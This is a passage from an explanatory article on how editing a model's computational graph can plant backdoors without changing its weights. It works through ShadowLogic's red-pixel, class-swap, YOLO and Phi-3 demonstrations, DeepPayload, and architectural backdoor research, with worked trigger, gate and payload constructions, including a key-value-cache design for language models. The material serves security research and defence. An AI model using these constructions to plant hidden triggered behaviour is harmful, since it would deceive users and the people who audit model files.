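# Computational graphs as an attack surface: changing a neural network's behaviour without touching its weights

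## What is a computational graph, and what does a model file contain?

A computational graph describes a neural network as a set of operations (nodes) and the data that flows between them (edges). The operations are ordinary arithmetic, such as multiplying two matrices, adding a vector or replacing negative numbers with zero. Developers use the graph to move a trained network from the program that trained it to the server, phone or camera that will run it. Many model files therefore contain both the numbers that training produced and the graph, which sets how those numbers are used and in what order.

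Much of the research on hidden behaviour in neural networks concerns the weights, the numbers a network learns in training. An attacker who poisons the training data, or edits the weights afterwards, can produce a network that behaves well until it receives an input the attacker has chosen. An attacker who can change the graph can also make the network give a wrong answer on a chosen input, without changing any of the weights. HiddenLayer, a company that sells security tools for AI models, demonstrated this on an image classifier, an object detector and a small language model, and named the technique ShadowLogic.

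### A network small enough to work by hand

The data in a graph consists of tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a shape. The Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX), an open specification for storing graphs, defines a tensor as a pair (V, S), where V lists the values, S lists the dimensions, and the length of V equals the product of the dimensions. A colour picture 224 pixels square has the dimensions 3, 224 and 224, so it contains 150,528 values. Weights are the tensors whose values come from training. An operator is the kind of computation a node performs, such as matrix multiplication, addition or comparison.

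Consider a toy classifier for card payments. Its input X is two numbers that describe a payment, and its answer is "fraud" or "normal". Four nodes do the work:

```
H = Gemm(X, W1, B1)
R = Relu(H)
S = Gemm(R, W2, B2)
Y = ArgMax(S)
```

Gemm multiplies its first input by its second and adds the third. Relu replaces every negative number with zero. ArgMax returns the position of the largest number, which here is 0 for fraud and 1 for normal. Real files look the same but are larger. mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction* shows a two-layer network in ONNX's text notation that differs from this one mainly in its last operator.

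Suppose training has produced a matrix W1 with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), a vector B1 = (−1, 0), a matrix W2 with rows (2, 1) and (3, 1), and a vector B2 = (0, 1). For the payment X = (2, 1), the first column of W1 gives 2·1 + 1·1 = 3 and the second gives 2·(−1) + 1·1 = −1. Adding B1 makes H = (2, −1), and Relu turns this into R = (2, 0). The second layer gives scores of 2·2 + 0·3 + 0 = 4 for fraud and 2·1 + 0·1 + 1 = 3 for normal, so the model classifies the payment as fraud.

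Changing one edge so that the third node takes H instead of R as its input makes the data bypass Relu. The score for fraud becomes 2·2 + (−1)·3 + 0 = 1 and the score for normal becomes 2·1 + (−1)·1 + 1 = 2, so the model classifies the payment as normal.

Changing a constant can have the same effect. Gemm has a few fixed settings, which ONNX calls attributes. One of them, beta, multiplies the vector that Gemm adds, and is usually 1. If we restore the original edge and set beta to 3 in the third node, fraud still scores 4, but normal scores 2 + 3·1 = 5.

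| Payment | Original graph (fraud, normal) | One edge moved | beta set to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4, 3: fraud | 1, 2: normal | 4, 5: normal |
| (1, 2) | 7, 4: fraud | 7, 4: fraud | 7, 6: fraud |
| (0, 0) | 0, 1: normal | −2, 0: normal | 0, 3: normal |

W1, B1, W2 and B2 are identical in all three columns. Both changes are graph edits, meaning changes to nodes, edges or fixed constants that leave the learned weights unchanged. A tester who tried only the payments (1, 2) and (0, 0) would see the same decisions from all three graphs. For (1, 2), moving the edge doesn't change the scores either, because H has no negative numbers for Relu to set to zero.

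### Inside an ONNX file

An ONNX file is a single structured record in Protocol Buffers, a binary format that Google developed. Its outermost layer, the model, consists mostly of metadata: the ONNX format version, the tool that wrote the file, free-form notes, and the operator sets the model relies on. The model also contains the graph, which under the ONNX specification has a name and lists of inputs, outputs, nodes and stored constants.

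Each node has an operator type, a list of input names, a list of output names and its attributes. It may also have a name, used only for diagnosis. An edge exists wherever one node's output name also appears among another node's inputs, so the file has no separate list of edges. In the toy network, the third node's input list contains the name "R", and changing that one letter to "H" moves the edge.

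The ONNX specification requires every node output to have a unique name and every node to come after the nodes that feed it. The graph may not contain a cycle, and the number and types of a node's inputs must fit its operator. ONNX supplies a tool that checks models against the specification. The edited toy graph obeys all of these rules, as would any competent graph edit, because the rules only require a graph to be well formed, regardless of who wrote it.

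The stored constants are called initializers. They are named tensors, and they normally include the network's weights. An initializer that shares its name with one of the graph's inputs is a default value, which the runtime may allow the caller to override; otherwise it is fixed. In an ordinary file for inference (running a model, as opposed to training it), the format does not distinguish tensors produced by training from those entered by hand. Learned numbers can also be stored outside the initializers, since attributes, according to ONNX, commonly hold coefficients from training. Showing that an edit left the weights alone therefore requires a record of which constants were weights.

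Large tensors can also be stored outside the main file. The initializer then gives the other file's name and, optionally, a position, a length and a hash of that file. Large models generally need this split because a Protocol Buffers message cannot exceed 2 GB. An attacker can then edit the small file that contains the graph without changing the multi-gigabyte weight file.

The operator-set version, or opset, determines which definition of each operator a graph uses. A graph uses the most recent definition at or below its own opset. In the example from ONNX's introduction to its concepts, the definition of the operator Add changed in versions 6, 7, 13 and 14, so a graph with opset 12 uses the version 7 definition and a graph with opset 15 uses the version 14 definition. ONNX's maintainers raise the opset number whenever they add, remove or modify an operator. ONNX's *API Reference* lists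 opset 28 for release 1.23.0 of the software, along with version 14 of the format, which is numbered separately.

Besides the standard operators, developers can declare custom operators, which a runtime must either support or refuse, and define functions, which are new operators with a body made of other nodes. A runtime may execute the body or substitute its own faster implementation. A single node in the main graph can therefore stand for many operations defined elsewhere in the file. A reader can inspect an ONNX file without running the model, using the command-line tool protoc to print it as text or the viewer Netron to draw it as a diagram.

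ONNX is a format, while ONNX Runtime is a Microsoft program that loads and executes ONNX files. By design, the ONNX specification favours no particular method of execution. An implementation may interpret the nodes one by one, translate the whole graph into machine code, or build it into hardware. It may also rearrange the graph in memory for speed, so the operations the processor runs may not match the nodes in the file one for one. The ONNX project describes the format as an intermediate representation, the general term for the form of a program that a compiler or converter works with between source code and the running program.

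The separation is convenient for an attacker because a graph edit doesn't require a flaw in ONNX Runtime or any other runtime. The altered nodes are valid instructions, and the runtime executes them correctly. The specification does limit what an edit can respond to. An inference graph has no memory, so the same input must give the same output every time, except where operators draw random numbers. A hidden condition therefore has to depend on something that enters the graph when it runs.

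### TensorFlow's GraphDef and SavedModel

TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, separates the graph from the trained values in much the same way. Its GraphDef is a Protocol Buffers message containing a list of nodes, each with a name, an operator, the names of its inputs and attributes. The complete package is a directory called a SavedModel. According to TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format*, the file saved_model.pb contains the program, the subdirectory variables contains the trained values, and the assets directory contains extras such as vocabulary lists. Another file stores hashes of the contents. Within saved_model.pb, a larger message called the MetaGraphDef wraps each graph, according to TensorFlow's overview of the format. Because the program and trained values are in separate files, it is possible to edit the graph without changing anything under variables.

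TensorFlow obtains the graph by tracing. It runs the developer's Python function, records the operations the function performs, and saves that record without the Python code. In the guide's example, the function multiplies its input by a variable v, so an input of 3 gives 3 when v is 1 and 6 when v is 2. Ten training steps then take v from 2 to 4.98, while the saved operation remains a multiplication. Here the weights change while the graph stays the same, the reverse of the toy network. A reviewer who reads the developer's source code has not read the saved graph, because the package does not include that code and someone could later change saved_model.pb without changing the code.

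A SavedModel can contain more than one computation. It may hold several variants of a model, though this is rare according to TensorFlow's documentation, and it lists named entry points called signatures, which are unrelated to cryptographic signatures. Each entry point leads to its own function, so an inspection has to cover the one that the server calls.

### Files that carry only weights

HiddenLayer built its examples in ONNX and states that the method works for any format that stores a graph, including TensorFlow, Apple's CoreML and Intel's OpenVINO. Its published demonstrations do not cover those three, so the wider claim rests on the structure they share with ONNX. The claim is reasonable, because when a runtime executes the list of operations in a file, changing the list changes the model. PyTorch, the library researchers now use to build most neural networks, can also export a model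 as a program that combines a graph with its weights.

More often, though, people share PyTorch models as weights alone. A state dictionary maps names such as "layer1.weight" to tensors. It contains no operations, so whoever loads it must already have the Python code that defines the network. Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, also stores tensors without operations. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of the header, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and can include free text. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The format has no field for nodes or edges. To edit the graph of a model shared as weights alone, an attacker has to change the loading code.

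Safetensors is called "safe" because it avoids pickle, the Python format PyTorch has used by default to store tensors. Opening a pickle file can run arbitrary code, and Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* gives the removal of pickle as the main reason for the new format. PyTorch's *Safetensors* also says the format allows only numerical data. But behaviour hidden in the weights consists only of tensor values, which the library does not check, so a safetensors file can carry it as easily as any other file.

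GGUF, a common format for running language models on personal computers, is closest to the weight-only files, although it stores settings as well as weights. ggml's *gguf.md*, the format's specification, describes a file of named settings followed by tensors. One required setting names the architecture, for example llama or falcon, which the program loading the file must implement itself. The specification discusses storing a computation graph only as a future extension, and gives the lack of a stable graph format as the main obstacle. The National Archives' *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in the British registry of file formats, lists weights, metadata and tokeniser data (the table that converts text into the numbered units a language model processes), but no graph.

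GGUF is hard to classify because of its settings. Some are used directly in the model's arithmetic, such as the small constant in the normalisation layers or the base frequency used to encode word positions. Changing one of these changes a constant in the graph that the loading program builds, so it is a narrow kind of graph edit, but it cannot add an operation that the program does not already implement. A GGUF file may also include a chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. The template is outside the graph because it acts on the text before the graph receives any input.

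### Conditions and loops

Behaviour that appears only when triggered needs a condition, and the standard operators provide several ways to express one. Comparison operators such as Greater and Equal output tensors of true and false values. According to ONNX's *Where* page, Where takes such a tensor and two others, X and Y, and returns X at the positions where the condition is true and Y elsewhere. According to ONNX's *If* page, an If node contains two complete graphs, one for each outcome. The runtime executes only the graph that applies, whereas Where needs both X and Y to be available before it can combine them.

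A graph can select between two values without either operator. Let c be 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise. For ordinary finite numbers, c·X + (1 − c)·Y then gives the same result as Where, using only multiplication, subtraction and addition. The toy network already contained a condition of this kind, because Relu treats negative and positive numbers differently. Moving the edge changed the decision only where that difference mattered.

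Loop repeats a stored graph, its body, and passes values from each round to the next. It can stop after a set number of rounds, when a condition fails, or at whichever comes first. An example on ONNX's *Loop* page has a fixed number a = 3, a running value b that starts at 6, and a limit of ten rounds. Each round computes a + b and a − b and makes a − b the new b. The loop continues if a + b was the larger result. Round one gives 9 and −3, so the loop continues. Round two starts from b = −3 and gives 0 and 6, so the loop stops. The number of steps depends on the data, unlike in a plain chain of layers.

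All of these have everyday uses. Microsoft's *ONNX Script*, a set of slides about writing ONNX graphs in Python, builds dropout from a condition, a comparison and a Where. Dropout is a training method that sets a random share of values to zero, so the code checks whether the model is in training, compares random numbers with the chosen rate, and uses Where to zero the values selected by that comparison. ONNX recommends loops for recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Object detectors use comparisons to discard boxes with low confidence, and language models use masks to exclude later words when processing each word.

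Some of these operators look odder than others. A Where node is ordinary in a language model, but an If node in a plain image classifier deserves an explanation, because ONNX's introduction advises developers to avoid tests and loops where they can, as they are usually slow and complex. If and Loop nodes also make a graph harder to read, because they hold inner graphs in their attributes, and a listing of the top-level nodes misses these graphs. ONNX's *Subgraphs and functions* points developers to a routine that also visits nested graphs, and warns that an inner graph can use values from the surrounding one without declaring them as inputs.

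### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen input pattern or internal condition, called the trigger, is present. HiddenLayer's triggers included a patch of pure red pixels in a picture, a particular word in a prompt, and an object detector recognising a person and a cup in the same scene. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input crafted to fool a network that nobody has tampered with. Neither of the toy edits above is a backdoor, because nobody chose which payments they affect.

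An attacker creates a graph backdoor by editing the computational graph. A weight backdoor is stored in the learned weights, and an attacker can put it there by editing the weights directly or by poisoning the training data. HiddenLayer traces the poisoning method to *BadNets*, a paper in which New York University researchers described an attacker who plants a backdoor during training.

| Kind of backdoor | What the attacker changes | Where the behaviour resides | What the attacker needs |
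|---|---|---|---|
| Graph backdoor | Nodes, edges or fixed constants | The graph | Write access to the graph, or to the code that produces it |
| Weight backdoor, by direct editing | Trained values | The weights | Write access to the weights, and a way to work out which values to change |
| Weight backdoor, by training data | Training examples | The weights | A way to get examples into the training set, and a training run that uses them |

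A graph backdoor can also add weights to the model file. HiddenLayer points out that an attacker could embed an entire second network in the graph to recognise the trigger. The file would then also contain that network's learned weights, although the original weights would not change. This still counts as a graph backdoor, because the added weights have no effect until new nodes and edges connect them to the model's input and output.

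## How can added or rewired nodes make a model misbehave on cue?

A graph backdoor has three parts. The detector computes whether the trigger is present, the payload is the change the attacker wants to make to the model's answer, and the gate lets the payload affect the answer only when the detector fires. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) uses two parts, a trigger detector and an "aggregation function" that merges the detector's signal with the rest of the network. Treating the gate separately makes it easier to see that an attacker can swap one gate for another and get the same behaviour.

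### A backdoor in a three-class model

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into three classes and gives one picture the scores z = (2.0, 5.1, 0.3). It picks the second class, which has the highest score. To make it pick the first class when the trigger is present, an attacker adds nodes that compute a number t, equal to 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. In the sketch below, "Detector" stands for the nodes that compute t.

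```
t  = Detector(X)
z2 = z + t × (100, 0, 0)
Y  = ArgMax(z2)
```

| t | New scores | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.0, 5.1, 0.3) | Second class |
| 1 | (102.0, 5.1, 0.3) | First class |

The vector (100, 0, 0) is the payload, and the multiplication by t is the gate. When t is 0, the new nodes add zeros to the scores, so a test on pictures without the trigger gives exactly the same results as before. The attacker also has to move one existing edge so that ArgMax takes z2 as its input instead of z. Otherwise the new nodes would have no effect on the answer.

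Adding 100 is crude. Most classifiers convert their scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Before the edit, softmax gives the original answer a probability of about 95%. Afterwards, the first class gets a probability so close to 1 that a computer would print exactly 1, and anyone who logs these probabilities might wonder why. The number 100 is also a guess, and the edit would fail on a model whose scores were more than 100 apart.

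Langford and colleagues published an example that avoids both problems by computing the payload from the scores. It first subtracts the highest score from all of them, which gives (−3.1, 0, −4.8) here and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the trigger is present, it then raises the first score by one more than the size of the lowest score, or 5.8. The result is (2.7, 0, −4.8), and softmax gives the first class about 94%. The first score then always ends up at 1 or more and the others at 0 or less, so the model picks the attacker's chosen class whatever the weights are.

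### The same condition without a conditional operator

A programmer would normally write this behaviour as an if-statement. Let z* = (6.0, 1.0, 0.5) be false scores that the attacker has prepared. The graph can switch between z and z* using an If node, a Where node or arithmetic, here (1 − t)·z + t·z*.

| t | If | Where | (1 − t)·z + t·z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Runs the graph for z: (2.0, 5.1, 0.3) | Takes z: (2.0, 5.1, 0.3) | 1·z + 0·z* = (2.0, 5.1, 0.3) |
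| 1 | Runs the graph for z*: (6.0, 1.0, 0.5) | Takes z*: (6.0, 1.0, 0.5) | 0·z + 1·z* = (6.0, 1.0, 0.5) |

All three compute the same function of t. The backdoor that adds 100 is a special case of the formula, because setting z* = z + (100, 0, 0) reduces it to z + t·(100, 0, 0). The gate can also store z and z* in a list and use t as the index, as HiddenLayer did in its language-model demonstration. The arithmetic gate needs only multiplication and addition, which practically every neural network contains, and no conditional operator.

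The constructions differ when t is neither 0 nor 1. If and Where require a true or false value, so t must be converted to one before they run, whereas the arithmetic version accepts any number. Suppose a detector gives t = 0.05 for a picture without the trigger. The backdoor that adds 100 then changes the scores to (7.0, 5.1, 0.3), and the model gives the attacker's answer. For this picture, any t above 0.031 is enough to cause the error.

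Langford and colleagues call such outputs faint detections. One of their remedies is to normalise the detector's output and raise it to a power. The fourth power of 1 is still 1, but the fourth power of 0.05 is about 0.000006, so the change is negligible even after multiplying by a payload of 100.

Detectors don't need comparison or logical operators either, because an attacker can build them from subtraction, addition and sign. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then 1 − a is NOT a, and the sum (1 − a) + (1 − b) is 0 when both are 1 and otherwise 1 or 2. The sign of that sum is 0 when a and b are both 1, and 1 otherwise, which is the logical function NAND ("not both"). NAND gates alone can build any logical function, so these three operations are enough to test for any fixed pattern of zeros and ones.

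These operations have no learned parameters, so training does not alter the test. The gate also has no single standard form to search for. Langford and colleagues randomly searched combinations of four operations and found 1,067 exact NAND gates and 7,709 nearly exact ones.

### One red pixel in a ResNet

HiddenLayer announced ShadowLogic in October 2024. Its first demonstration used ResNet, a common design for image classifiers, with the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet picture collection. A solid red square in the top left corner of the picture triggered the attacker's chosen answer, "tench", a freshwater fish that is class 0 in ImageNet.

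The detector works on preprocessed colour values, so it cannot test for "red 255" directly. Before the picture reaches the graph, a program outside the model resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, divides each colour value by 255, subtracts an average for that colour and divides the result by a standard deviation. HiddenLayer set its thresholds on the resulting numbers. The formula pixel value = 255 × (average + standard deviation × threshold) converts the thresholds back to colours.

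| Colour | Average | Standard deviation | Threshold | Pixel value | Whole numbers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | Above 2.15 | Above 249.2 | 250 to 255 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | Below −2.0 | Below 2.04 | 0 to 2 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | Below −1.79 | Below 0.83 | 0 |

Only 6 × 3 × 1 = 18 of the 16.8 million possible colours pass, but a single matching pixel anywhere among the 50,176 in the resized picture triggers the detector. The square and its position in the corner only make the demonstration easy to follow. An attacker could use a far less visible mark, and an ordinary picture could contain a matching pixel by accident.

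Ordinary photographs probably set off the trigger rarely. A red coat or a stop sign in daylight also reflects some green and blue light, and resizing blends isolated pixels with their neighbours. Computer graphics are more likely to set it off, because the standard full red in drawing software is exactly (255, 0, 0). A screenshot with a red arrow, a chart with a red line or a product photo with a pure red logo could be classified as a tench. So could a photograph of a very bright red lamp, if the camera records the light at the top of its range. HiddenLayer shows pictures with colours close to the trigger, but doesn't report how many false alarms occur in a large collection.

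The gate and payload follow the multiply-and-add pattern of the three-class example. HiddenLayer writes that it multiplied the detector's output by a constant, added the product to the model's output, and set the constant to 0. A constant of 0 would leave the model's output unchanged, so the 0 is more likely the position of "tench" in the list of classes, with a large number added at that position.

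The published evidence is a table of eleven pictures, each with and without the red square. The edited model classified all eleven originals as before and labelled all eleven marked versions "tench". The unedited ResNet classified each picture the same way with or without the square, so the square alone does not cause the misclassification.

That is good evidence that the nodes work as described, but it doesn't establish the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor produces the attacker's result. It is even weaker evidence about the rate of false alarms. Even if the eleven pictures were a random sample, finding no false alarms among them would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate as high as 24%. SecurityWeek's *ShadowLogic Attack Targets AI Model Graphs to Create Codeless Backdoors* repeats HiddenLayer's account and describes no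 independent test.

Because the rule is so simple, its success depends mainly on whether the red reaches the model unchanged. It usually does when a red square is pasted into an image file, but a red card held up to a camera probably won't work, because the lighting and the camera's processing would have to leave the blue value at exactly 0.

### A trigger too faint to see

Ma, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification*, hide the trigger in changes too small for people to notice, altering each colour value in a picture by at most 1 out of 255. A new branch of the graph multiplies every value in a copy of the input by 10,000 and rounds it. The attacker chooses the changes so that nearly all the results are even. For example, a colour value of 14 becomes 14/255 × 10,000 ≈ 549, which is odd, but raising it to 15 gives 588,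 which is even.

The detector then counts the even numbers with ordinary mathematics. The expression (1 + cos(πx))/2 equals 1 when x is even and 0 when x is odd, so summing it over the whole picture gives the count S. The branch outputs e raised to the power α(S − β), where β is the count needed to fire and α sets how sharply the output rises.

In an ordinary picture with 1,000 values, about half would be even by chance. With β = 900 and, for illustration, α = 0.1, the output is then e⁻⁴⁰, which is practically zero. If all 1,000 values are even, the output is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The exponential function therefore acts as a gate without a comparison operation.

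Ma and colleagues add this output to the data at ResNet-18's average pooling layer, just before the final classification, where its large value overwhelms what the network has computed. The payload does not specify a class, so the wrong answer depends on the weights of the last layer. The trigger is almost invisible, but it relies on exact pixel values. Resizing or compressing a prepared picture would probably disrupt the pattern of even numbers, whereas a patch of pure red would often survive.

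### Triggers made from the model's own answers

A detector can also use what the model has already computed, so the attacker does not have to mark the input. In a second ResNet demonstration, HiddenLayer made the model answer "Pomeranian" whenever it would have answered "German shepherd". In its table of four unmarked pictures, the German shepherd is labelled a Pomeranian, while the Pomeranian, the Yorkshire terrier and the coral fungus keep their labels.

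In the three-class example, an attacker could build such a swap without computing t as a separate number. Suppose the first class is Pomeranian and the second is German shepherd. The new graph replaces the first score with the larger of the first two, and the second with −100. The scores (2.0, 5.1, 0.3) become (5.1, −100, 0.3), so the model now labels a German shepherd as a Pomeranian. The scores (4.8, 1.9, 0.2) become (4.8, −100, 0.2), and the label is still Pomeranian. If the third class had the highest score, it still does. A single Max operator acts as both detector and gate, so the three parts of a backdoor need not be three separate groups of nodes.

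The swap is less conspicuous than a red square because nobody has to alter a picture, but it is easier to find by testing. The model misclassifies every German shepherd, including those in the developer's own test set. If all 1,000 classes are equally common in that set, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to overlook, but a table of accuracy by class would show that the model never gets this breed right.

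HiddenLayer applied the same idea to YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of models that find objects in images and video and draw a box around each. HiddenLayer chose a scene containing both a person and a cup as the trigger because someone could produce it in front of a camera, without editing the image. When the model detects both, the backdoor removes the person from the results.

YOLO has separate outputs for small, medium and large objects, and a person and a cup may appear in different outputs depending on their distance from the camera. Just before each output, the graph joins the numbers for the detected objects' classes with those for their boxes. HiddenLayer copied the class numbers before all three joins, merged them and compared the result with a mask for "person" and "cup". An If node then returned either the original output or a version without the person.

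This detector relies on YOLO's original weights, which can already find cups from different angles and in different light, so the attacker only needs to add a few nodes that combine the results. The attacker is limited to objects the model can already detect. The detector also repeats the model's mistakes, so if YOLO misses the cup, the person still appears in the output.

HiddenLayer reports that the edited model runs in real time with no loss of performance, and supports this with a video comparison but no timing figures or success rate over a set of scenes. The trigger is also common. A camera in an office or café would film people with cups all day, so a test with ordinary footage from such a place could expose the backdoor even if the tester didn't know the trigger. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would need a rarer combination. In a later demonstration on a small camera model,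 HiddenLayer used the red square again, this time to suppress the answer "person".

### DeepPayload and the trained detector

Three years before ShadowLogic, *DeepPayload* (Yuanchun Li and colleagues, 2021) showed how to insert a detector and a gate into compiled models, the form in which developers ship neural networks inside phone apps. An attacker who unpacks an app has neither the training data nor the source code, so Li's team used reverse engineering to recover the graph, then added a new path from the input to the output. They did not need to know how the original model worked internally.

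Their detector was a small neural network trained to recognise a particular object in a photograph. It had 30,625 parameters, or about 120 kilobytes at four bytes each. The researchers left the original weights unchanged and built the if-else gate from arithmetic, using sign, Relu and masks of zeros and ones.

A trained detector outputs a probability p, which these operators can convert to 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.5, for instance, Relu(p − 0.5) is zero when p is at most 0.5 and positive otherwise, so its sign, t, is either 0 or 1. The graph then multiplies the attacker's output z* by the mask t and the model's output z by the mask 1 − t, and adds the results, which is the formula (1 − t)·z + t·z* again.

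Li and colleagues tested the attack on five models with photographs collected from 30 people, which gives it a firmer basis than HiddenLayer's example pictures. They tried three physical triggers: an alert icon, a hand-written sign and a face mask. The 93.5% success rate they report is the detector's overall accuracy for the alert icon, which also counts photographs without the icon that it correctly left alone. The detector caught 89.3% of the photographs that contained the icon, 73.2% of those with a face mask and 58.1% of those with a hand-written sign. These lower figures are the ones to compare with an attack success rate, and they show how much harder it is to recognise an object in a real photograph than a fixed colour in a file.

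The attack added less than 2 milliseconds to each run and lowered accuracy on normal pictures by between 0.9 and 1.4 percentage points. Some loss is expected with a trained detector, since each false alarm may replace a correct answer. The researchers also examined 116 Android apps with neural networks and found 54 vulnerable, including popular apps and some used for security.

### Where the added logic sits

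Li and colleagues' path from input to output is an example of what Langford and colleagues call a separate path. The detector's signal reaches the point of use without passing through the network's own layers, so those layers cannot distort it. HiddenLayer's red-pixel backdoor has the same layout. HiddenLayer's YOLO backdoor is a very short version, with both the detector and the payload next to the outputs.

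*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) presented an earlier separate-path design. It introduced the architectural backdoor, a graph backdoor built into a network's design so that it still works after retraining. The trigger was a checkerboard. For each small region of the picture, the detector computes one average that grows when the region contains bright pixels and another that grows when it contains dark pixels, then multiplies the two. The product is large only where bright and dark pixels lie side by side, as in a checkerboard.

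The graph adds this product to the data after the layers that extract features, and a large value makes the model's answer almost random. Many ordinary pictures also produced a faint signal, so the design worked only if the attacker added it before training and the network learned to tolerate the disturbance. Langford and colleagues' exact detectors output nothing on normal inputs, so an attacker can add them to a trained model without changing its weights.

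With a shared path, the signal travels through the network's own layers. For example, the graph could set the second layer's entire output to zero whenever the trigger is present. The later layers then run as usual on useless input and give a poor answer. This is easy to arrange if the attacker doesn't need a particular wrong answer.

Forcing a particular class this way is much harder, because the altered data must still produce that class, such as "cat", after passing through all the later layers. Langford and colleagues note that the difficulty grows with the complexity of the dataset. This arrangement is also the most affected by an imperfect detector. When they loaded trained weights into an edited ResNet-18 whose detector had an average error of 0.1, accuracy fell from 92.96% to 90.76% in the version with a shared path and a chosen class. Accuracy stayed at 92.96% in a separate-path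 version with the same detector error, which was designed only to make the answer wrong.

An interleaved path leaves the network's normal data flow and rejoins it several times. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes a different partial trigger controlling each of these steps, all of which must fire before the output changes. One fragment might leave a small mark in the data after an early layer if the picture contains a red patch. A later fragment might act only if it finds both that mark and a blue patch. Neither fragment does anything harmful alone, and a reviewer who found one would see only part of the condition.

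Langford and colleagues built twelve versions, combining the three placements with two kinds of detector and two aims. A "targeted" version forces a chosen class, while an "untargeted" one only makes the answer wrong. One kind of detector uses fixed constants stored in the graph, and the other uses only operators. Each row below covers two versions, one with each kind of detector.

| Placement and aim | Extra running time | Extra lines of model code |
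|---|---|---|
| Separate, targeted | 4.6% and 6.0% | 7 to 8 |
| Separate, untargeted | 4.3% and 5.4% | 6 to 9 |
| Shared, targeted | 4.5% and 11,380% | More than 100 |
| Shared, untargeted | 3.5% and 4.4% | 6 to 8 |
| Interleaved, targeted | 6.2% and 7.7% | 16 to 20 |
| Interleaved, untargeted | 6.4% and 8.0% | 15 to 22 |

All twelve had an attack success rate of 100% and did not reduce accuracy on normal pictures. The researchers tested them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using a checkerboard added to the image data. A fixed rule should succeed every time on an exact digital pattern, so the 100% confirms that the constructions are correct but does not predict how well they would work with a printed trigger and a camera.

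An attacker would probably choose a separate path, which can force a chosen answer with seven or eight lines of code. There is little reason to build a more troublesome shared path for the same result. The one extreme slowdown, 11,380%, occurred in the shared-path version that had to produce the target class from operators alone, and anyone running that model would notice the delay.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler et al., 2025) describes an edit that adds connections between different users' requests that a server processes together, so it fits none of the three placements.

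## How does a graph backdoor work in a language model?

Unlike an image classifier, which runs its graph once for each picture, a language model runs its graph once for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, so a 200-token answer takes about 200 runs. The input is a list of whole numbers, each standing for a token, and the output is a score, or logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary. A program outside the graph uses these scores to pick the next token, usually one of the highest-scoring, and runs the graph again.

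A typed trigger word is easier to detect than a colour in a photograph, because the same word usually produces the same whole-number tokens. The payload is harder to build. An attacker can force a single token the way HiddenLayer forced "tench", by raising its score above the rest. To force a whole sentence, the graph must raise the next token's score on each run, so it needs some record of how much of the sentence has already appeared.

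### The key-value cache

An inference graph keeps no data between runs, but a language model needs information about earlier tokens to continue a text. Each of its layers computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys, and the result determines how much of each earlier value to mix in. As ONNX's *In-place KV Cache for Attention* explains, recomputing all the keys and values on every run would be inefficient, so the model stores them in a key-value cache and reuses them. The first run processes the whole prompt. After that, each run receives only the newest token and the cache.

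ONNX Runtime's *Configuration reference* lists the past keys and values among the graph's inputs and the updated ones among its outputs. The program that runs the model passes this updated cache back in on the next run, so the memory consists entirely of data that leaves the graph and comes back.

The key-value cache lets a condition carry over from one run to the next. When the trigger appears, added nodes can overwrite a few numbers in the cache, and others can read them on the next run. A backdoor needs only a handful of the numbers in the cache. The example model in ONNX Runtime's reference has 32 layers. For each token, every layer stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each, so each token adds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers to the cache.

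The model also uses the cached keys and values to write its text, so overwriting them could have side effects. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) presents a single change to the cache as a way to make a model reason in steps. *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?* (2025) describes an attack that steers the conversation without changing the visible prompt, by replacing a block of the cache with values from a different topic. Neither method edits the graph, but both show that an attacker who stores data in the cache risks disturbing the model's ordinary answers.

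The stored condition could outlast a single answer if the cache is kept between turns of a conversation. AMD describes a feature of ONNX Runtime's text-generation software that keeps it, so that the model processes only the new text. Clearing the cache after each answer might not help, because a chat program would then normally resend the whole conversation, including the trigger. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, which covers leakage between users, also places its language-model trigger detector in the cache.

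### A fixed sentence from Phi-3

HiddenLayer's announcement of ShadowLogic also included a demonstration on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft language model. When the prompt contained the word "ShadowLogic", the edited model answered "Model has been jailbroken, will now follow all instructions". The edit only made the model print this sentence and did not jailbreak it, which would mean getting it to ignore its safety rules.

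The edit has three parts. An input checker outputs 1 if the prompt contains every trigger token. A cache checker tests whether an earlier run left a mark in the cache, which also records the position reached in the sentence. An output editor returns the attacker's next token if either check succeeds, and otherwise returns the model's own scores.

The following toy version forces the sentence "All is well", treating each word as one token.

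| Run | Tokens that enter | Trigger in input? | Mark read from cache | Output | Mark written to cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole prompt | Yes | None | "All" | Word 2 is next |
| 2 | "All" | No | Word 2 is next | "is" | Word 3 is next |
| 3 | "is" | No | Word 3 is next | "well" | None |
| 4 | "well" | No | None | The model's own choice | None |

The trigger enters the graph only on the first run. Without the mark in the cache, the backdoor would force "All" and the model would then continue normally. A text classifier does not have this problem because it gives its whole answer in one run.

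HiddenLayer supports the Phi-3 result with a video, and reports neither a success rate nor a test for false alarms.

### Accidental triggers in long texts

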